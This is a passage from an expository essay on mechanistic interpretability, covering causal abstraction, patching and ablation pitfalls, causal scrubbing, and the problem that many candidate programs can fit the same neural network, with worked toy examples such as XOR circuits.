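where $\mathbb{E}$ is again an average over text and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. A weight of 5 between features that never fire together becomes 0. A weight of 0.1 becomes 0.8 if the fraction is 8.

After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But the second example shows that a tiny weight can rise to the top of the list just because its features often appear together. The formula also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the product $a_i a_j$ is always 0, so the adjusted weight is 0 however important the connection is. These weights also leave out everything that passes through attention. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* improves on the same idea with its measure of effectiveness,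 but suggests that finding better features would help more than refining the measure further.

Global weights were much easier to read on a narrow task. The team gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most connections between these features then had a sensible interpretation. For example, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" and another for "7 plus 8" both feed a feature for "say a number ending in 5". Such connections are close to readable code, and they apply to the whole set of sums rather than to one prompt.

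Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers can plot exactly what each feature does on every possible sum. But Ameisen and colleagues still made many mistakes when they first labelled the features from examples of text. They took the feature for 6 + 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5, a mistake that a problem such as 7 + 8 would expose. They expect labels to be worse where nobody can list all the inputs, as with the many slightly different features for refusing a request.

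### Replications and the attention problem

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later replicated and extended the method. The group includes several of the method's inventors, so this isn't a fully independent check. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a mechanism that researchers already understood, so that they can compare the graph with an existing explanation. Anthropic has released an open-source library for making the graphs.

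Outsiders still need a dictionary of features for the model they want to study. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one Nvidia H100 chip takes about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. They say separate transcoders for each layer, or even plain neurons, can also produce useful graphs.

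Replicating the method doesn't explain the attention patterns. To explain them, researchers would have to consider features in pairs, because an attention score depends on both the token receiving information and the token that might supply it. With 30 million features, there are 900 trillion possible pairs for each attention head. The problem is much smaller on a single prompt. If about 235 features are active on each token, two tokens have at most about 55,000 pairs between them. The relevant computation may also be spread over several heads, so examining one head at a time could be misleading.

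Attention is easier to explain in the one-layer transformer of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, where it depends only on the tokens and their positions. In a deeper model, attention in later layers also depends on features that earlier layers compute, so explaining it requires reliable labels for those features too.

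## What do interventions on features and weights prove?

When researchers replaced the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment showed the effect of changing the features, which example texts can't show. Such interventions usually prove something narrower than the explanation researchers attach to them, though some descriptions of them are very confident. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says activation patching allows "definitive causal claims".

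### Two meanings of "causal program"

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. An intervention replaces one rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. A network's equations already form a causal model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers know this model with complete certainty, down to each parameter, and can read every variable and intervene as often as they like.

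If "the network is a causal program" means only this, it's true of every network, including one with random weights. The disputed claim is that a much shorter model, written in labelled features, gives the same answers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network's known but opaque details. Unlike the full equations, the shorter model has labels and can be wrong about the network.

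### When does a short model match a network?

Causal abstraction is a definition of what it takes for the short model to be right. A researcher first proposes an alignment, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable in the short model, translates the neurons' activations into that variable's values, and ignores the remaining neurons. The short model *H* is then an abstraction of the network *L* if

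$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention *i* that has a translation. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the resulting activations with τ. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention with ω and runs the short model. The two results have to agree.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about shapes. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A short program for this is:

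`P = (shape1 == shape2)`
`Q = (shape3 == shape4)`
`answer = (P == Q)`

For triangle, triangle, triangle, square, *P* is true and *Q* is false, so the answer is "false". We can give the neurons aligned with *P* the activations they have for square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where *P* is false. In the short program, *P* and *Q* are now both false, so the answer changes to "true". If the network's answer changes too, the network has passed one test. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of patching an interchange intervention.

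The 81 possible inputs (3⁴) give 81² = 6,561 ways to choose one input to run and another to patch from, or 81³ = 531,441 ways if *P* and *Q* get their values from different inputs. Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network by hand to pass all these tests, and checked with code that it does. A network that had memorised the 81 answers would also get every input right, but it might have no neurons that behave like *P*.

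For a network trained on the same task, they report that looking at the weights gives no insight into whether it runs this program. Earlier work instead searched for a rotation of the hidden layer's axes and found one under which the program was an abstraction of the network. Searching for a rotation is a practical response to the change-of-basis objection, but allowing any rotation also makes it easier for several different programs to qualify as abstractions.

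Large networks rarely match a short program perfectly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate abstraction. A common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network and the short program give the same output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) emphasises that any such score is an average over the tests someone chose to run. A program that is wrong about one kind of case can still score 99% if only 1% of the patches involve that case.

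### Ablation, patching and weight edits

These three kinds of intervention answer different questions, which the invented car unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\cdot\text{window} + 2\cdot\text{wheel} - 3)$, can illustrate.

If we ablate the wheel neuron by setting it to 0, the car unit never fires, so the car unit needs the wheel neuron. But the same would happen if the car unit copied the wheel neuron and ignored windows. Geiger and colleagues note that ablation studies try to establish whether a model uses a concept and don't characterise how. This also applies to Olah's removal of the right-facing head detector.

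We can learn more about how the inputs combine by patching. Suppose we take the wheel neuron's activation from a photograph of a car and patch it into a photograph with a window but no wheel. The car unit's output rises from 0 to 1. If we patch it into a photograph with neither, the output stays at 0. So the wheel neuron has an effect only when there is a window, as the AND reading predicts.

Ablation and patching change a variable's value, whereas a weight edit, which Geiger and colleagues call a soft intervention, changes a rule. Setting the weight from the wheel neuron to the car unit to zero removes only that connection, so detectors for bicycles and tractors can still use the wheel neuron. Ablating the neuron would affect all of them. Being able to predict the result of such a weight edit is roughly *Zoom In*'s standard for understanding a circuit.

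### Testing what an explanation leaves out

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a stricter test. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph and matches each node to part of the network. The procedure then works backwards from the output, replacing activations in every way that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right. If the network's performance drops, the hypothesis is missing something.

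In Redwood's example, the input includes three numbers. The hypothesis is that activation *A* represents "the first number is above 3", *B* represents "the second number is above 3", and a later activation represents "*A* or *B*". The third number and another activation, *C*, supposedly don't matter. This permits two kinds of replacement:

- When the input is (5, 6, 7), *A* can take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both.
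- *C* can take its activation from any input at all, and so can the part of *A* that depends on the second or third number.

If a later layer uses the exact value of the first number, replacing the activation for 5 with the activation for 8 will probably harm performance. The random replacements also test whether everything the hypothesis omits can be ignored. An explanation of InceptionV1's car detector that mentions only 75 of its 12,800 weights would pass only if performance held up when the inputs arriving through the other 12,725 changed randomly.

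Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. In the proposed explanation, two attention heads check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and that the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Redwood also used the method to test and gradually improve an explanation of how a two-layer model continues repeated text (the "Aunt Sally" behaviour).

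The test checks only whether the network treats two inputs alike when the hypothesis does, which Redwood acknowledges is "not strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses". For example, the labels "the first number is above 3" and "the first number is at most 3" for *A* divide the inputs into the same two groups. Both labels permit exactly the same replacements of *A*'s activation, so the test can't show which label is right.

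### When removing either part changes nothing

Suppose that a network computes "*A* or *B*" like this:

$$\text{out} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B) - \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$$

If *A* and *B* are both 1, the output is 2 − 1 = 1. If we ablate only *A* or only *B*, the output is 1 − 0 = 1. Someone who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though both have positive weights and removing both together reduces the output to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) states that a component whose patching has no effect is "not on a causal path" between the change in the input and the change in the output, but that rule fails here.

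Restoring *A* can reveal an effect that removing it misses. If we start from an input where *A* and *B* are both 0 and restore *A* to 1, the output of an OR rises from 0 to 1. The output of an AND stays at 0 in this test, but it falls from 1 to 0 if we remove *A* from an input that has both parts.

| Circuit | Effect of removing *A* when both are present | Effect of restoring *A* when neither is present | Interaction |
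|---|---|---|---|
| *A* or *B* | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| *A* and *B* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the difference between the other two. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that this holds in general, so the effect of removing a component always equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction with the rest of the network. They measured the interaction in a well-known GPT-2 Small circuit that picks the right name to continue a sentence. When a sentence names Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including "name mover" heads that copy the right name and "backup" heads that can copy it when the name movers are missing.

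Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with a normal prompt and one in which no name was repeated, and measured the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. Restoring one name mover changed the gap by 2.58, more than any other head, but removing it changed the gap by only 0.29, ranking it twelfth. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration and between 15th and 128th by removal. Heads that detect the repeated name ranked higher by removal than by restoration, because their output is useful only when the rest of the circuit is running.

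One backup head even reversed its role, slightly harming performance in the intact model but helping once the name movers were removed. Ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit reduced the gap by 4.75, more than the 3.68 from ablating all 144, because without the circuit the other heads push towards the wrong name.

How much the two methods disagree depends on the prompts. When the paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the methods ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the names task in GPT-2 Medium, the correlation was 0.15. Using very similar prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, though. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues only swapped the names, the two rankings nearly agreed, but ranking by removal left out four heads that the original researchers had included in the circuit.

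They also tested 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, which researchers use to evaluate circuit-finding methods. The interaction was essentially zero in 99 of them. A method that does well on these networks may therefore do much worse on a trained one, where a component's effect depends more on what else is active.

Testing many inputs can reveal an overdetermined part, but only if the other part is inactive on some of them. If *A* and *B* are independent and each active half the time, replacing *A* with its value on a random input changes the output in a quarter of cases. If *B* is active 99% of the time, the figure falls to 0.5%, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

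### Later layers compensate for a removed one

In the OR example, *B* activates the same whether or not *A* is present. But McGrath and colleagues found that parts of a language model change when another part is missing. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated every attention and MLP layer, one at a time, by patching in its output from 15 other prompts.

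They then compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the most likely next token. Its total effect is the change in that score when they ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may depend on the missing output.

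After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that directly adds 10 to the score would seem to add only about 3. The compensation was also quite regular. For ablations of attention layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation.

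This model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suspected that dropout teaches models to compensate. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may also be more robust to ablation. The damage caused by removing a component is therefore a poor way to rank its importance, although some signal remains because the compensation is incomplete.

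A similar process occurs in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. They suggest that this helps explain why people have to amplify features so much to change a model's behaviour. If so, an edit that works only at ten times a feature's usual strength is weak evidence about what the feature does at its usual strength.

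### Values the network never produces

An intervention can also create an effect that doesn't occur in normal use. Suppose a neuron's activation *n* is between 5 and 7 on every real input, and a later unit computes ReLU(4 − *n*), which is therefore always 0. If we ablate the neuron by setting *n* to 0, the later unit becomes 4 and may change the output. The result is correct for the altered network, but the connection plays no part in the original network's behaviour.

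Averages can cause the same problem. For example, the average of Gao and colleagues' "which quote" neuron could be close to zero, which represents neither a double nor a single quotation mark. For reasons like this, Redwood recommends replacing activations with their values on other real inputs. But even these values can create combinations that never occur. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a value from one input may be incompatible with the context of another.

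Patching a direction instead of a whole layer adds a further difficulty. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can make a model behave as if a feature had changed even when the model doesn't use that subspace to represent the feature. A toy layer with two neurons, *d* and *o*, shows how:

- *d* is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore *d*.
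- *o* is 0 on every ordinary input, but the output would rise by 3 if *o* were 1.

The network uses the feature through some other route. Suppose a researcher patches the diagonal direction, halfway between the *d* and *o* axes. The layer's activations are (−1, 0) without the feature and (1, 0) with it. To match the position along the diagonal that the activations have with the feature, the patch adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0), which produces (0, 1). The output rises by 3 because the patch activates a route through *o*, which was 0 in both original runs. This makes the diagonal seem to be the feature's direction, even though the network never uses that route. Makelov and colleagues call such a route a dormant parallel pathway.

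Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching subspaces needs additional evidence, not that researchers should give it up. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also cover some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

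The objection to the definition seems reasonable, since almost any direction in a large layer will have some part that later weights ignore. The problem in the toy layer is that the other part, *o*, never varies on ordinary inputs. A researcher can check for this by patching the two parts separately. Neither patch has an effect, because later layers ignore *d* and *o* is 0 in both runs.

### How much depends on the set-up?

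*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites Zhang and Nanda's finding that patching results can vary substantially with the metric and method. It also cites Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to treat a result as evidence of a causal contribution under a specified set-up rather than as a full account of the model's algorithm.

Each intervention requires running the model again, so large studies often estimate the effects from gradients, a shortcut called attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) notes that the method is now standard in automated searches for circuits, even though nonlinearities can make it unreliable. For example, if a unit computes ReLU(*a* − 1) and *a* is 0, a small increase in *a* has no effect. The gradient is therefore 0, and so is the estimated effect of raising *a* to 3, although the true effect is 2.

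Published circuits can also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to several circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model. This doesn't prove that those connections were irrelevant, because their effects may have been overdetermined.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and all three results hold on new examples. Combining these tests is much better than relying on a single intervention, because the methods fail in different ways. For an OR of *A* and *B*, removing *A* has no effect while *B* is active, but restoring *A* when both are off brings the behaviour back. For a dormant pathway, patching the direction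 works, but ablating the layer should have little effect.

### A chip with a known design

Biologists have long worried about how much they can learn by removing parts. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) recounts a joke by Yuri Lazebnik about how a biologist would study a radio. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, while the biologist would remove one transistor from each of a hundred radios and report that some of them now buzz.

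Jonas and Kording ran something like this experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied popular methods from neuroscience to a classic microprocessor, which people understand at every level, so they could compare the findings with the truth. They simulated the chip running three early video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one game. A transistor does a tiny step of a general computation, and nobody designed one for Donkey Kong, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because removing it stopped only that game. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure without meaningfully describing how the chip processes information.

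The experiment itself worked, because the game really did need that transistor. The mistake was in the name.

### Can an intervention test a label?

The car unit's "wheel" neuron, which may respond to any circle, has the same problem. If researchers patch its activation from a photograph of a car into a photograph of a window and the car unit fires, they have shown that the neuron affects the car unit, but not whether it detects wheels or circles.

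Causal abstraction labels a network's activations by translating them into the values of variables in a short program. For intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues construct this translation by running the network and the program on the same inputs and matching each activation to the value the program computes. If every circle in those inputs is a wheel, a program with a variable called "wheel" and one with a variable called "circle" produce the same translation and the same score on every patch.

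The researchers can separate the two labels without a patch by showing the network an input such as the round café table and reading the neuron's activation. If the neuron fires, patching that activation into the photograph of a window further shows only that the car unit responds to it as it would to an activation from a real wheel. So the intervention shows that the neuron affects the car unit, while the choice of images tests whether "wheel" is the right name for the neuron.

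## Can several different programs fit the same network?

A program with a variable called "wheel" and one with a variable called "circle" can get the same score on every patch, but both compute the result in the same steps. Programs with different steps might also pass the same tests, in which case passing wouldn't show which of them the network runs.

### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers debated this question long before anyone asked it about neural networks. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the proof using a rock. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. In seven minutes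 the rock passes through seven physical states, $s_1$ to $s_7$, all different because its surroundings keep affecting it. If we define A as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton would.

Chalmers replies that this mapping covers only what happened to the rock in those seven minutes. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move from A to B however it came to be in A, and it would also have to behave correctly for transitions that never came up. Researchers test conditionals of this kind when they intervene on a network.

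That requirement is too weak on its own. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it satisfies the conditionals for every automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs, Chalmers adds a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Since no two input histories lead to the same physical state, one can match each physical state to the state the automaton would be in after that history. A device that has such a memory and a dial but always outputs zero would therefore implement a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

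Chalmers's solution is to use programs whose states have several parts. Each part must have its own region of the physical system and be able to vary independently. Arbitrary mappings fail this test because every combination of parts has to lead to the right next state. A false implementation could pass only if every part kept a record of all the others. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such a system is still a counterexample in principle, and thinks his definition needs a further condition.

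In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running its program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. A trace records only one run, so it has the same limitation as an attribution graph.

### Counting explanations of XOR

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. They trained very small networks on logic functions such as XOR (one input or the other, but not both) so that they could list every candidate explanation.

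An invented XOR network shows how rival explanations arise. Its inputs *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, and it computes

$$u = a + 2b, \qquad v = 2a + b$$

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + v), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 3), \qquad \text{out} = \frac{p - 2q}{3}$$

| *a*, *b* | *u* | *v* | *p* | *q* | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
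| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

One person could read *u* as "*a* or *b*", since it is at least 1 whenever either input is on, and *v* as "*a* and *b*", since it reaches 3 only when both are. The output is then "*u* and not *v*". Another person could swap the labels and read the output as "*v* and not *u*". Both readings match all four rows, but they contradict each other about what *u* detects.

Patching refutes both. If we patch *u* = 1 from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0), the output is 1/3, which rounds to 0, but the first person predicts 1. Patching *v* = 1 from (0, 1) into the same run refutes the second person.

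In the trained networks, however, several explanations often passed the patching test. One XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues took two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate variables. Both formulas fitted, giving a total of 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

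They also started from circuits. In the same network, 85 circuits each computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, logic gates could be assigned to a circuit's neurons in 535.8 ways consistent with their activations, which makes about 45,500 explanations. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of these explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one of these explanations.

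These totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because they count the same formula in different neurons as separate explanations. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so it's easy to match. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, but larger networks had more. On a more realistic task, distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, the team still found 3,209 circuits that worked in the last few layers of the network.

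Later studies found something similar in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs vary slightly, a circuit-finding method may pick a different one of these interchangeable circuits, and a researcher could mistake that circuit for a specialised mechanism. It is not yet known whether circuits made of dictionary features have this problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained models, testing every subset of a group on natural-language questions. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

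### When the mapping can be any function

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, instead let the mapping use any reversible function of a layer's activations. They prove that every program for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are
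- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the program's variables
- the network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values real inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers normally test.

The second condition plays much the same role as Chalmers's input memory. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough function can recover the input from that pattern and compute what the program would do with it. The function can then select activations that lead to the answer the program requires, so much of the program would be in the mapping rather than the network.

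The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a mapping, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as mappings. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the task was to continue a sentence with the right name. Their program had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The two smallest models never learned this task, but the mappings could still align the program with them. For randomly initialised models of every size, the mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. A model with random weights hasn't learned to choose the right name, so the mapping must have supplied most of that ability.

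The researchers also tried a version of Geiger and colleagues' shape-matching task. With linear mappings, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the program's variables are in the earlier layers. With non-linear mappings, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location depended on the kind of mapping. Accuracy still exceeded 80% in a randomly initialised network. But in practice some programs were much harder to fit than the theorem might suggest. For a program that simply copies the first input into a variable, accuracy stayed near 50%, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping network was too limited to learn it.

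### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons. The explanations found for random networks are a similar warning.

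The proposed safeguard is to run the same interpretability method on *B* copies of the network with randomised weights. If the explanation scores at least as well on *k* of those copies as it does on the trained network, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, of which 4 do as well, this is 5/101, or about 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to linear probes for three properties. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing at telling whether a film review was positive or negative, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test. For the latitude and longitude of places, probes on the last layers of Pythia 160M clearly beat probes on randomised versions. Much of the information that probes find is already in the input tokens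 and survives a pass through random layers.

This test would reject Sutter and colleagues' most flexible mappings, which did just as well on random models. But it can't choose between two programs if both fit the trained network better than they fit any random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this check a low bar. It recommends that researchers also state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them.

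*Position* (2026) asks researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. A claim based on patching, for instance, may assume that the chosen components cover every causal pathway and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one. The study that identified GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing names didn't state that the circuit was complete.

### Simpler mappings and shorter programs

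The most obvious response to the theorem is to forbid complicated mappings, and Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the names task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex mapping was nearly perfect from the start. The accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Linear mappings therefore seem to depend much more on what the model has learned.

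Even so, they sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may add something of their own. Restricting mappings to linear ones also makes sense only if the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and there is evidence that networks don't store some concepts that way. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings in this case but say they can't formally justify this.

Several programs can fit the same network even when complicated mappings are banned. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 placements in the neurons themselves, without rotating the axes. The ban is still worthwhile, because without it every program would fit.

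Another option is to prefer the shortest explanation. Consider two formulas for XOR, "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)" and "(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)". With "and", "or" and "not" as the basic operations, the first takes four operations and the second takes five. If "*x* and not *y*" counts as one operation, both take three. The ranking therefore depends on which operations the researcher chooses as basic. Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation for having one more node, and report that they couldn't single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments.

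In some cases, no preference for simplicity can decide between programs. Suppose that *A* and *B* both copy the input and the output is "*A* or *B*". A circuit with only *A* reproduces the output, and so does one with only *B*. They are equally short, and exchanging *A* and *B* changes nothing, so there's no basis for choosing between them. Choosing either would also be a mistake, since the network uses both.

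### New inputs and new interventions

Testing on new inputs is a better way to rule out candidate programs. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear mapping with one set of names, and its accuracy was low when they tested it with another. In their main experiments, non-linear mappings had passed tests on unseen examples, so the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a relevant way, such as by using different names.

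But new inputs can't separate programs that agree on every input, as all formulas for XOR do. We can sometimes separate them by intervening on the network instead. In the network that computes "*A* or *B*", suppose we set *A* to 1 when the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but a circuit with only *B* would output 0, so we can rule that circuit out. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only *A*, which leaves the one that contains both.

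As long as some candidate fits perfectly, adding interventions can only reduce the number of perfect fits. Choosing which interventions to add was easy here because we knew the design, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls finding the right ones in larger networks an open problem. Interchange interventions alone may not be enough, since both formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried had already passed them.

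### What do the weights settle?

Reading the weights can sometimes make up for not knowing where to intervene. The weights contain connections from both *A* and *B* to the output, so an explanation that includes only one is visibly incomplete.

In the invented XOR network, the weights also refute both readings of *u* and *v*. Adding the two equations gives

$$u + v = 3a + 3b$$

and the later neurons use only this sum. The network is counting how many inputs are on, and its output is 1 when the count is 1. Neither *u* nor *v* does the job of an "or" or an "and". We can reach this conclusion without a single patch.

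The random language models would probably also fail if the program had to agree with the weights. A researcher would have to show how the network's own weights compute "ABAB or ABBA" from the tokens, and how later weights use the result to choose a name. Having an additional neural network do this work during translation wouldn't be enough.

Still, the weights fix the arithmetic but not how to divide it into variables. The change-of-basis argument lets us replace *u* and *v* with their sum and difference. Later neurons don't depend on the difference, which is a good reason to prefer the sum-and-difference description. In a large model with interference, nearly every later neuron may depend slightly on every variable, so it would be much less clear which description to prefer.

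Checking a reading against the weights only on ordinary inputs doesn't single out one reading either. Méloux and colleagues required each gate to agree with how a neuron's activation followed from the neurons before it, and hundreds of readings per circuit still passed. The weights narrow the choice most when someone can derive what they do for every possible value, as in the XOR network. ARC's experience with the AlgZoo models suggests this derivation becomes difficult very quickly.

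### More than one correct description

The second layer of the XOR network has two acceptable readings. In the arithmetical reading, *p* is three times the number of inputs that are on, and *q* is three times the excess over one. In the logical reading, *p* is "*a* or *b*", *q* is "*a* and *b*", and the output is "*p* and not *q*". If we round the output to 0 or 1, the logical reading also passes every interchange intervention on *p* and *q*. The two readings don't conflict, because the logical one is a coarser version of the arithmetical one.

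Chalmers accepts the same thing for physical systems. One computer can run several programs, and one program can implement another. He says that which description we use may depend on our purposes, but whether it fits the system is an objective question. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, worries more about systems that implement several automata at once, because he thinks they undermine the claim that running the right computation is enough for having a mind, but we don't need that claim to explain a neural network.

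Accepting several levels doesn't remove the whole problem, however. The two readings of *u* were at the same level and contradicted each other. Méloux and colleagues deliberately counted only explanations with the same goal and the same way of simplifying, so most of the competing explanations they found aren't just coarser or finer versions of one another.

They also consider a pragmatic answer, that an explanation only has to support prediction and control. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really runs still needs evidence that singles one out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation, but in need of support from other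 theory. One reason is that causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes it hard to assess explanations that are partly right.

The pragmatic answer works only where the competing descriptions make the same predictions. Suppose that the XOR network receives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5. Then *p* is 3, *q* is 0 and the output is 1, as predicted by the arithmetical description, which is built from the weights. To use the logical description, we first have to decide whether 0.5 counts as on or off, but it predicts 0 either way. It is wrong here even though it passed every test on inputs of 0 and 1.

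## How much tracing does trust in a detector require?

Someone who only gives the XOR network zeros and ones can ignore its odd behaviour at 0.5. Likewise, how much anyone needs to know about a dog-head detector depends on what they want to claim about it. Here are four claims about neuron 409 of layer 4b, with the least evidence that could support each:

| Claim | Least evidence | How far back to trace |
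|---|---|---|
| It fires on dog heads in familiar photographs. | Tests of the neuron on a random sample of such photographs | Not at all |
| It does this by combining eyes and a snout. | The weights from the eye and snout neurons, tests of those neurons' labels, and an intervention on them | One or two layers |
| It will behave the same way on unfamiliar images. | An account of the mechanism, and tests under the new conditions | To the earliest features that the new conditions disturb |
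| Nothing except a dog head ever makes it fire. | A bound that covers every possible image | To the pixels |

### What tests and a little tracing can support

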